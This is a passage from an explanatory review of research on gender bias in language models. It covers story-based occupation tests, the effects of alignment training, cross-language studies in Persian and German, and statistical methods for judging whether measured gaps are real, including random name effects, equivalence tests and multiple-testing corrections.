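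### More women, in nearly the same order

Chen and colleagues tested ten models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models. All of them wrote mostly about women, who typically made up between 65 and just over 80 percent of the characters. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men did so in only 5.

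Individual jobs were more lopsided than these totals suggest. In every model, men made up less than 20 percent of the characters in the median occupation. If women are 65 percent of all characters and half of the occupations have fewer than 20 percent men, the other half must average at least 50 percent men. So the models made many jobs almost entirely female and kept a smaller group largely male, rather than simply adding some women to every job.

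To compare the models with the labour market, Chen and colleagues subtracted the real share of men in each occupation from the share in a model's stories, then averaged the differences. The averages ran from −0.14 for Gemma 2 2B to −0.29 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which means the stories had 14 to 29 percentage points fewer men than American workplaces. The researchers also compared the stories with the stereotype ratings and got averages from −0.19 to −0.35. This second comparison adds no information about the models, because the measure only subtracts one average from another. The two results therefore differ by the same 5.4 points for every model, which is the amount by which the ratings are more male than the labour data.

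An average deviation can't show whether the jobs are in the right order. A model that made every nurse a man and every mechanic a woman could still score zero. Chen and colleagues compared the order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It is the share of occupation pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite order.

| Model | Average deviation from labour data | Tau with labour data | Tau with stereotype ratings |
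|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −0.29 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Gemma's 0.74 means that its results matched the raters' judgments about which job is more male in roughly 87 percent of pairs. As in the invented example, the names shifted heavily towards women, but the jobs largely kept their familiar order.

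All ten models agreed more closely with the ratings than with the labour data, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models mirror what people believe about jobs more than who does them. The consistent direction of the difference supports this conclusion, but the difference is small, between 0.03 and 0.12, and they report no test of whether it exceeds chance. Part of it may also come from the data. For instance, the labour statistics put writers and authors in one category, while the raters scored them separately, so only the ratings can rank one above the other.

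### Did alignment cause the shift?

Like several researchers who study hiring, Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment training made the models favour women. Their evidence is a comparison with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had no such training. They report in one passage that men appear in 82.0 percent of GPT-2 XL's stories, but in another they describe its output only as more balanced or leaning male.

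Even at 82 percent, the comparison can't support the conclusion. GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different, older text. It was not trained to follow instructions, so when given a request for a story, it continues the text of the request, and the result may not be a story with a main character. Any of these differences could change the count.

A better test follows one model through its training. Gadhia and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage. They asked each copy for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating a gender. Compared with the base model, which had only learned from text, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage of practice on tasks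 that a computer can check. For a job in which the base model made half the characters women, these increases correspond to 70, 73 and 76 percent women.

Two details weaken what looks like strong support for the alignment explanation. The base model can't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the beginning of a first-person description to continue, but asked the later copies for a story. The biggest jump therefore coincides with a change of prompt. The three later copies shared a prompt, and their odds rose from 2.31 to 3.14 times the base level, but the margins of error overlap widely.

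Alignment probably added to OLMo 3's lean towards women, but it is unlikely to be the only source. The base model already made more of its characters women than the labour data would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. GPT-2 XL, which also had no alignment, leans towards men, so something in the training text or the prompt must account for the difference.

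How it did so is unclear. In the example answers used for training, female words such as "she" were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations involved men. A model that copied those proportions would not have moved so far towards women.

The stereotypes remained after all the training. Across the four copies, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The 15 occupations are a small sample, chosen partly because the base model treated some mostly male jobs as female, and OLMo 3 7B is a small model. Still, the result makes it more plausible that training can change the overall count without changing the order of the jobs.

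### A correction or a new distortion

One can read a surplus of women in stories as a correction. Chen and colleagues grant that more women in male-dominated fields might challenge existing stereotypes. Although most real engineers are men, a girl loses nothing by reading about a female engineer.

The other reading is that the models have replaced one false picture with another. Chen and colleagues warn that readers may come to believe that women dominate occupations where they don't.

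If the models were correcting stereotypes, they should add women to the mechanics and men to the nurses. *Generating the Modal Worker* found that the models added women mainly in prestigious professions such as engineering, software development and biology, where women were most over-represented. The models' nurses were women even more often than in reality, and manual labour remained male. This pattern fits an effort to make women visible in the professions, but not an effort to loosen the link between gender and work.

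Counting characters also doesn't measure how varied their stories are. In a separate experiment, Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender and measured how much the content varied between stories. Training after the base stage made stories about men clearly more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after the first of these later training stages and too small to distinguish from zero after the others.

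### Persian names for jobs, sports and colours

Most of these studies use English, where a pronoun often reveals the character's gender. Persian has no gendered pronouns, so a name is the main clue. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models to suggest a name for a person with a given academic field, profession, favourite sport or favourite colour, without asking for a story. They used 66 fields and ten each of professions, sports and colours, ran every prompt 100 times in Persian, and repeated the test in English.

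The models gave almost no women's names to engineers, plumbers and carpenters, or to people who like football, wrestling or boxing. In both languages, they nearly always gave women's names in response to prompts that mentioned pink or purple. Gemini 2.0 Flash never suggested a woman's name for Persian prompts about engineering and technology. But Kalhor and Bahrak cite a UNESCO figure that women make up about 70 percent of Iran's engineering and science graduates, and they suspect that the models apply Western stereotypes to Iran.

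They conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian than in English, which conflicts with their own index. The index, which has the same formula as the neutrality score, is higher in English for every model except Gemini. This is probably because it measures how far a field is from an equal split, but not in which direction. In Persian, most academic fields leaned heavily towards men, while the English prompts produced more women. A field with 80 percent women gets the same score as one with 80 percent men, so the index doesn't show that women are scarcer in Persian.

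The neutrality score's lack of a sign also undermines one of Kalhor and Bahrak's explanations. They attribute the lower scores for academic fields than for other domains to male-leaning engineering and female-leaning education offsetting each other. The two would offset each other in a signed skew score, but both add to a neutrality score, so a lower score means that the names within the fields were closer to evenly split by gender. The Persian counts are also noisier than the English ones, because the two name classifiers disagreed on 13.16 percent of the Persian names and only 3.48 percent of the English names.

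### Grammatical gender in German

German has the opposite problem because its grammar marks gender almost everywhere. A teacher is either a "Lehrer" or a "Lehrerin". The first word means a male teacher, but many speakers also use it for a teacher of any gender, a convention called the generic masculine. A German version of "write a story about a teacher" might therefore suggest a man before the model writes anything.

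Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided job titles by describing the person, for example as someone who works on a building site. They still needed a noun for "person". German has "die Person", which is grammatically feminine, and "der Mensch", which is masculine, but both can refer to a woman or a man.

The nouns influenced the models anyway. When the prompt contained no stereotype, the gender of the invented person matched the grammatical gender of the noun in 53 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini produced 64 percent women overall and matched the grammar 80 percent of the time. If half the prompts used each noun, that implies about 94 percent women after "die Person" and 34 percent after "der Mensch". A researcher who had used only one of the nouns would have reported a strong lean towards women or a clear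 lean towards men, depending on the noun.

Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest match, 53 percent. Because it made 93 percent of its characters women, its match could hardly have gone above 57 percent, so the low score does not show that grammar had little effect on it.

These results also show that not all models favour women. In German, four of the eight did, and the other four produced between 62 and 72 percent men. One of those four had no safety training, which fits the alignment explanation, but the others included ordinary chat models such as Mistral Nemo.

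In another part of the study, the prompts contained a stereotype about work, hobbies or personality. Each of the eight models followed it in 58 to 68 percent of the texts whose gender was clear, which converts to a stereotype score of +0.16 to +0.36. Again, the models differed in which gender they favoured but followed the same stereotypes.

### When the model avoids gender

Job stories rarely test whether a model will leave a character without a gender, because models nearly always give a worker a gendered name. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) used talking animals instead. They gave six models the start of a story in which one of seven animals, such as a bear or a cat, says where it must go, and had each model write up to three more sentences. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

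Of the 23,800 stories, 57.2 percent used "it" or no pronoun, 40.6 percent made the animal male and 2.2 percent made it female. How much bias these figures show depends on whether the researcher counts the first group, which Lum and colleagues' rule excludes. The table shows the skew (male minus female) for all stories and for only the gendered ones. The row for people comes from 1,327 readers of the data-journalism site *The Pudding*, who completed nearly the same story.

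| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Skew, all stories | Skew, gendered stories only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | +0.08 | +0.56 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | +0.28 | +0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | +0.31 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | +0.63 | +0.95 |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | +0.26 | +0.50 |

Mistral looks about as biased as the readers when every story is counted, but its score is close to the maximum when only gendered stories are counted, because only 9 of its 4,200 stories were about female animals. Leaving out the ungendered stories also hides how often each model gave the animal a gender. OLMo 3 did so in only 15 percent of its stories, and GPT-5.1 did so in 67 percent.

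Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender does not remove bias if female characters disappear as a result. They report that the models were six times less likely than people to invent a female animal. However, the readers' version of the story was always set at a river, and 2.8 percent of the animals in the models' river stories were female, so the difference between comparable stories is closer to fivefold. Their argument still holds at that figure, but someone who thinks the ideal story assumes nothing about gender could reply that OLMo 3 came closest to that ideal.

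GPT-4o, which was tested in both this study and the one on job stories, wrote mostly about women when the character had an occupation, but its animal characters were 40.2 percent male and 2.8 percent female. A general tendency to write female characters can't explain that. Finkley and colleagues chose animals because they expected developers to have adjusted their models for stories about doctors and flight attendants but not for stories about bears. The contrast is consistent with that expectation, but training on children's books, which are full of male animals, could also produce it.

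### When a few names make up the count

A model asked for a hundred stories about a lawyer may use far fewer than a hundred names for the lawyer. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for a story 20,000 times, with no further instructions. The name Elias appeared in 26.5 percent of the stories, Mara in 16.7 percent and Elara in 13.1 percent. The models also paired names with particular jobs. Elias, for example, was often a lighthouse keeper.

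Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured the repetition in 20 models and four languages. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The average was 7.3 percent, about what a model would produce by choosing evenly from 14 names. A model's most common name typically went to more than a fifth of its characters. Neither study's prompts specified occupations, so names could be more or less concentrated in a role-to-name test.

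When a model repeats a name, the count is still correct, but it can depend heavily on that one name. If Elara is the lawyer in 22 of 100 stories, then 22 readers do get a story about a woman. If the other 78 lawyers are evenly split, women make up 61 percent of the total, and the whole surplus comes from Elara. If the next version of the model uses Elias instead, the share of women drops to 39 percent, even if the model's treatment of lawyers hasn't changed. The share would also drop to 39 percent if the name classifier labeled Elara as male, because that one error would miscount all 22 stories.

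Testing more occupations does not average this out if the same name turns up in all of them. A model that overuses the name Elara would show a lean towards women in 106 jobs as readily as in ten, and those 106 results would not be independent evidence. The stereotype score is less affected, because a name that is equally common in every job shifts all the shares alike, and on a balanced list that shift cancels out.

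Banning the names a model uses most is a poor remedy. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names, other names became common instead, such as Hemlock in Gemma 3. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in American birth records also fell from 52 to 20 percent, which would make it harder for a classifier to infer gender from names reliably.

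The origin of these habits may help explain why Gadhia and colleagues could not trace the lean towards women to their word counts. Hamilton and Mimno had found 11 words typical of model fiction, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". When they searched the stories used in the later training of OLMo 3, only 3,053 of 78,958 contained any of these words. If so few examples can determine which name a model uses most, the overall balance of "he" and "she" in the training data is a weak guide to the gender of the characters it will invent.

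A more useful precaution is to publish the most common names for each job and the share of women calculated with and without the top name. Chen and colleagues released their stories, so anyone could check in how many of the 35 heavily female occupations the high share of women comes from a few names.

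## Working out whether a gap is real

Name-to-outcome tests can rely too heavily on a single name, as story tests can when a model keeps reusing Elara. A researcher who collects 1,000 ratings for Emily learns a lot about how the model treats that name but little about how it treats women's names in general.

### Counting names instead of ratings

Suppose a researcher has a model rate four women's names and four men's names 1,000 times each. The women's names score 0.1 points higher on average. Ratings of each name vary with a standard deviation of 1. The names also differ from each other, so even with unlimited ratings, the averages for names of the same gender would have a standard deviation of 0.2.

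The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate. If the researcher treats all 8,000 ratings as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4000} + \frac{1}{4000}} = 0.022.$$

The gap is 4.5 times as large as that, and a ratio of about 2 is usually enough to call a result statistically significant. But this calculation ignores the differences between names. With $k$ names per gender, $m$ ratings per name, a spread of $\sigma_n$ between names and a spread of $\sigma$ between ratings of one name, the standard error is

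$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_n^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\right)} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.04}{4} + \frac{1}{4000}\right)} = 0.143.$$

The gap is now only 0.7 times its standard error, and a different set of four women's names could easily have scored below the men's. You can get the same standard error, 0.143, without special software by averaging the ratings for each name and then comparing the four women's averages with the four men's.

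Using more names would greatly reduce the standard error. With the same names, it can't fall below 0.141 however many ratings each name gets, so more ratings would barely help. Each row of the table uses 4,000 ratings per gender.

| Names per gender | Ratings per name | Standard error | Gap of 0.1 divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.143 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.067 | 1.5 |
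| 100 | 40 | 0.036 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.026 | 3.8 |

Researchers commonly plan for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. In this example, a true gap of 0.1 meets that standard with about 100 names per gender. With four names per gender, the chance of detecting it is roughly one in ten, however many ratings the researcher collects.

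The naive calculation would also show a significant gap about 76 percent of the time if the model had none, instead of the intended 5 percent. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments that use words as test material. They found that tests allowing for only one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

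The problem takes its name from *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973), a critique of the statistics in psychological research on language. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny called it pervasive but largely ignored and reanalysed several well-known data sets. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the cases in the experiment are the only ones of interest, and random if they stand for others the researcher might have used. In a name test, gender is a fixed factor, but names are a random one if the conclusion is about women's names in general.

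Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, write that many researchers expect a large enough number of participants to guarantee a result. They cite one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items to judge. The imbalance can be far greater in audits of language models, because ratings are easy to collect and good names are scarce.

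Treating names as fixed is defensible if the conclusion is about those names alone. For example, 8,000 ratings may be strong evidence that a model rates four particular women's names above four particular men's names, but few readers want to know that. A better objection to treating names as a random sample is that researchers seldom draw them at random and instead take the most common ones. Even a correct standard error then only describes what would happen with other names chosen in a similar way.

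The correction matters more when names differ more. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and estimated the spread between names at only 0.004 standard deviations. If the worked example used that value instead of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.023 and the gap would be clearly significant. A researcher therefore has to estimate the spread, and four names per gender are too few to estimate it well.

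A large spread between names can also be a finding in itself. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that models described identical résumés differently depending on the name, without consistently favouring any group. The paper calls this "symmetric instability", which an average gap would not show.

### Pairing résumés and spreading names

Pairing two versions of the same résumé also makes the estimated gap more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the two versions of a résumé correlate at $\rho$, the differences have a standard deviation of

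$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts this part of the error to about a third of what it would be if the women's and men's names were on different résumés. An unpaired test would need ten times as many résumés to get this error as low.

Ratings of the same résumé are not independent, so each résumé should count as one observation. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. This gave them 14,904 pairs of a woman and a man. Before testing the overall gap, they averaged the six differences for each résumé, which left at most 2,484 observations.

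Pairing fails if the names end up on different résumés. This happened to Vohra and Ravikiran in a side test of reworded instructions, where Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white names under one wording. Their schedule for assigning names had accidentally put the Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those given white names. When they compared scores on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

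Even with perfect pairing, each name belongs to only one gender. For a test that puts every name on every résumé, Judd and colleagues' formulas give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{2\sigma_n^2}{k} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Rk}},$$

where $R$ is the number of résumés and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gender gap from one résumé to another. The quality of the résumés has dropped out, but the spread between names has not. Adding résumés shrinks the outer two terms and leaves the middle one alone.

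Judd and colleagues show that giving each résumé its own names is more efficient than reusing one set for all of them. In the worked example, 4,000 names per gender with one rating each would reduce the standard error to 0.023. Keita and colleagues came close to this design. They used between 670 and 1,452 different full names in each group and put no name on more than 12 résumés. However, the first name signals gender, and different full names can share a first name, so the number of different first names matters more than these totals.

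Occupations raise the same issue in role-to-name tests. When Lum and colleagues calculated margins of error for their story scores, they allowed for chance in the stories but treated the prompts, including the 40 jobs, as fixed. With 30 stories per job, the standard error of the skew is then at most 0.03. If the jobs instead stand for jobs in general, and the difference between the shares of men and women has a standard deviation of 0.5 from job to job, the standard error becomes 0.08. A claim about how the model portrays work should use this larger figure, while the smaller one is right for a claim about those 40 jobs.

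### A Japanese hiring study

Studies with several random factors usually need a mixed model, a regression that estimates the average gap while allowing for differences between résumés, names and language models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used one to test whether the preference for women in English-language hiring tests also appears in Japanese. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 60 American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, in the standard Japanese format. Five language models scored every résumé from 1 to 10 for two jobs, under each of 12 women's and 12 men's names.

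This is a crossed design, since every résumé meets every name and every model. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{woman} + u_i + v_j + w_p + \text{error},$$

where "woman" is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and $u_i$, $v_j$ and $w_p$ are adjustments for the résumé, the language model and the pair of names. The full version also allows for the length of the name, because Japanese women's names tend to be shorter. The estimate of $\beta_1$ is +0.162 points in favour of women, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.121 to 0.203. As a check, Hoffstedde and colleagues also removed the names, and the gap nearly vanished in the four models they could test that way.

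The adjustments are necessary because models use the scale so differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores averaged about 3.8, while the other models' averages were between 6.5 and 7. But the adjustments only move all of a model's scores up or down together. They don't let the gender gap vary between models, résumés or names, and that variation determines whether the result would hold for new ones. Judd and colleagues recommend including terms that let the gap vary, called random slopes, wherever the data allow it.

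The gap differed between models. In standard deviations of the paired differences, it was 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-4o. Treating those five values as a sample of models gives an average of 0.25 and an interval from about 0.09 to 0.42. The paper's interval, which doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of models, is 0.18 to 0.26. A preference for women still looks likely in similar models, but its size is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

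Names are harder to assess. Hoffstedde and colleagues paired them by popularity, so adjusting for pairs accounts for whatever two names such as Haruto and Honoka have in common, which may be nothing. It does not account for how Haruto differs from other men's names. With 12 names per gender, the interval would reach zero only if the average scores of names of the same gender had a standard deviation of at least about 0.18 points. A standard deviation of 0.05 would widen the interval only to between 0.10 and 0.22. A table of average scores for the 24 names would show which figure is closer to the actual standard deviation.

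The number of observations is also unclear. The design produces 7,200 pairs of scores without special instructions, but the main result lists 2,976, and Hoffstedde and colleagues don't explain the difference. The interval for finance alone is narrower than the one for both industries together, although half the data should give a wider interval. The researchers also got a software warning that at least one source of random variation was estimated at or near zero. They take this as a sign that their regression may be too complex for the data.

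Even a flawless analysis would support conclusions only about names like those in the test. The researchers chose popular names whose endings and written characters strongly signal gender, and excluded any that suit both genders. The names came from records of children born in Japan between 2008 and 2022, the oldest of whom turn 18 in 2026, yet the test gave them to candidates for jobs such as doctor and finance manager. Every candidate had the surname Sato. The result therefore extends to other popular, clearly gendered names of that generation, but may not hold for the names of people now in mid-career, or for rare or ambiguous names. Choosing such similar names probably made the estimate more precise, but Judd and colleagues warn that gaining precision this way makes results less general.

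### Why scores without a sign run high

Even a balanced model gets a neutrality score above zero by chance, because the score adds together accidental surpluses of women and men that would cancel out in a signed gap.

To see how large this effect is, let $d$ be the true difference between the shares of men and women for a job, and let $s$ be the standard error of the measured difference $\hat{d}$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the absolute value follows what statisticians call a folded normal distribution, with the average

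$$E|\hat{d}| = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2s^2} + d\left[1 - 2\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For a share of women $p$ and $n$ stories, $s$ is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A model that picks each gender half the time has $d = 0$, and the formula reduces to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. That is 0.146 for 30 stories per job (the exact value is 0.144) and 0.092 for 75. Four times as many stories would halve the bias.

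The score overstates the true difference most for models that are nearly balanced. With 30 stories per job, a true difference of 0.10 produces an average score of about 0.17, while a true difference of 0.60 produces an average score close to 0.60. A developer who reduces the true difference from 0.10 to zero would see the average score fall by only 0.02. Lum and colleagues used the folded normal distribution to calculate margins of error for the neutrality score, but that doesn't correct the score. The average pay gaps that Nghiem and colleagues calculated without regard to direction must also be somewhat too high.

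In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarising how much a program's accuracy differs between groups, including the average absolute deviation and the difference between the best and worst group. All six came out too high in simulations. Dividing the same people into more groups increased the overestimate, because each group was smaller and its measured accuracy noisier. An audit that divides its data by both race and gender can therefore appear to find more bias than one that uses gender alone.

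Their remedy is to use the variance, for which the size of the error is known. If $Y_k$ is the measured result for group $k$, $\sigma_k$ is its standard error and $K$ is the number of groups, the corrected estimate is

$$\text{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2.$$

The subtraction removes the variation that chance alone would produce.

A common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and records how much the result changes. Each new sample adds noise to what is already in the data, so Lum, Zhang and Bower subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result as from the original estimate. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, all with the same true accuracy. The 95 percent intervals never contained the true variance, zero, when the variance was uncorrected or corrected only once. With the double correction,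 99.7 percent of them did.

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum, Zhang and Bower trained a program on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners that the program recognised appeared to differ by race and by age, but with it, the intervals for those differences included zero.

The variance measures how much jobs differ from each other, whereas the neutrality score measures their distance from equal shares. The same idea works for that distance if the researcher squares it. For a job with $n$ stories,

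$$\frac{n\hat{d}^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

equals the true $d^2$ on average. Suppose 18 of 30 characters are women. The measured difference is 0.20 and its square is 0.04, but the corrected value is only 0.007. Some jobs will get negative values, which should stay in the average, since they offset the jobs that chance has pushed up. The square root of the final average is then a typical distance from equal shares.

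A less mathematical solution is to simulate fair coin flips for the same number of jobs and stories and publish their score next to the model's. If the coin flips score 0.14, a model's neutrality score of 0.16 is little evidence of a real gap.

### Testing many jobs and many models

A study of 106 occupations and ten models can test 1,060 gaps. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 53 of them would be significant even if no model had any bias, and a researcher who described the most striking of these would be reporting random variation as bias.

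The simplest protection is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here means accepting only p-values below 0.00005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.) This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also hides many real gaps. Most recent audits use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

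$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05,$$

and accepts it along with all the smaller ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran applied this correction to 36 planned comparisons, covering four groups (one of them women), three kinds of decision and three question formats, and none was significant afterwards. In lending, Black names scored 0.045 points higher than white names, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074 and a p-value of about 0.003, which would look convincing if it were the only test. But with 36 tests of unbiased models, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 84 percent if the tests are independent. To pass the correction, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014 unless several others are also very small.

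Researchers who correct for multiple tests have to decide which tests to group into a family. Keita and colleagues assigned the models two recruiter roles. For each role, they ran 555 tests and corrected them in 31 separate families, such as the 30 comparisons between races for one model and one instruction. Even if there were no real differences, one or two of those 31 families would be expected to contain a false finding. Smaller families make real gaps easier to detect, but readers should check how many families there are before counting the significant results.

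Correcting for the number of gaps tested doesn't account for a researcher trying many ways of calculating one gap. Keita and colleagues therefore recalculated each salary result in 48 ways, for instance with different limits on extreme salaries, and reported the whole range of results. The gender gap remained in all 48.

Estimating how much the gap varies across jobs is often more useful than listing the occupations where it is statistically significant, because the list leaves out the average gap and the spread around it. A mixed model with occupation as a random factor estimates both. It also pulls extreme estimates for single jobs towards the average, most strongly where there is little data.

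### When a test finds no gap

In the worked example with four names per gender, the gap was not significant. With so few names, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to +0.45 points, so the result is consistent with the model treating women and men alike or favouring women by four times the measured amount.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model in the Japanese study without a significant gap. Its interval runs from −0.01 to +0.15 standard deviations, so its true gap could be as large as the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which was significant. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to ignore gender, Llama's gap was 0.125, which was significant. The intervals with and without the instruction overlap heavily, so these results don't show that the instruction created a bias. Showing that two gaps differ requires testing the difference between them.

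Showing that a gap is negligible requires an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. If it does, the data rule out a larger gap in either direction.

Vohra and Ravikiran ran an equivalence test for Black names in hiring. For margins, they used effects published in an earlier study of charitable aid, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. On ratings, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points, and the equivalence test ruled out anything above 0.084. The ordinary 95 percent interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, just excludes zero. Before correction for multiple tests, the data therefore suggest that the gap is both real and smaller than the margin.

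For rankings, the first sample could only rule out a penalty larger than 0.174 places, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected four times as much additional data and lowered the limit to 0.052. They disclosed that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. To calculate the new limit, they stopped treating names as random because their earlier regression did not cleanly separate the effect of names from that of race. The limit therefore applies more to the 40 names tested than to names in general. For lending and triage, the ranking data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places. Vohra and Ravikiran report no equivalence test for women's names, so their results do not prove that the models treat women and men equally.

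They also ran a check that more audits could copy, adding artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not reliably distinguish a gap that small from zero.

Some null results are evidence against a large gap. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of −0.11 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.35 to +0.13 points if the pairs are treated as independent. The true interval is wider because many pairs share a job advertisement or a name, but an average gap of several points still looks very unlikely.

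Showing equivalence, meaning that any gap is smaller than a chosen limit, takes about as much data as detecting a gap of that size. In the worked example with 40 ratings per name, if the model has no gap, a researcher would need about 110 names per gender for an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is within 0.1 points of zero. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points would take about 100 names per gender.

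## When stereotypes in one domain point in different directions

An equivalence test can show that an average gap is close to zero, but this may be only because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In education, for example, many people picture a nursery teacher as a woman and a professor as a man. A model that rates women lower for professorships and men lower for nursery jobs may have no average gap in education, even though it treats men and women unequally for both jobs.

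Opposite gaps can also occur within a single job. A model may describe a woman more warmly than a man with the same record but suggest a lower salary for her. In other domains, people disagree about which way the stereotype points. If a model's answers favor the wife in a couple's quarrel, one researcher may say they follow a stereotype about women and relationships, while another may say they go against a stereotype about men being in charge.

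### Four jobs and three summaries

Suppose a test covers four jobs in which women hold 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent of the positions. The gaps in interview invitation rates (women's minus men's) are −4, −2, +2 and +4 percentage points, so women do worse than men in the mostly male jobs and better in the mostly female ones.

The mean gap is 0. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 3 points. A third summary is the slope, which is how much the gap rises for each additional percentage point of women in the job. If $x_i$ is the share of women in job $i$, $g_i$ is the gap, and a bar marks an average over the jobs, then

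$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(g_i - \bar{g})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{400}{4000} = 0.1.$$

A job with 10 percentage points more women than another typically has a gap 1 point more favourable to women. The table compares this model with three other invented ones.

| Gaps in the four jobs | Mean | Mean absolute gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, +2, +4 | 0 | 3 | +0.1 |
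| +4, +2, −2, −4 | 0 | 3 | −0.1 |
| +1, +3, +7, +9 | +5 | 5 | +0.1 |
| −3, +3, +3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The mean makes three of these models look unbiased. The mean absolute gap shows that they are not, but it is the same for a model that follows the stereotypes and one that reverses them. (Chance also pushes it above zero, as it does the neutrality score.)

The slope distinguishes those two models but doesn't measure the overall level. It is the same in the first and third rows, even though women are ahead in every job in the third. It also doesn't show the pattern in the last row, where women do worse at both ends and better in the middle. A researcher needs both the mean and the slope, plus results for several groups of jobs to check that a straight line fits. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* found a similar result in stories, where women outnumbered men but the jobs stayed in nearly their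 stereotypical order.

The mean also depends on which jobs are on the list. Adding a second job like the one that is 10 percent female would lower the first model's mean from 0 to −0.8 but leave its slope at 0.1.

A mean of zero doesn't show who bears the cost, either. Suppose the four jobs attract equal numbers of applicants, divided between women and men in the same proportions as the workers. Most women then apply for jobs in which women are ahead. For the first model, weighting each gap by the number of women who apply gives

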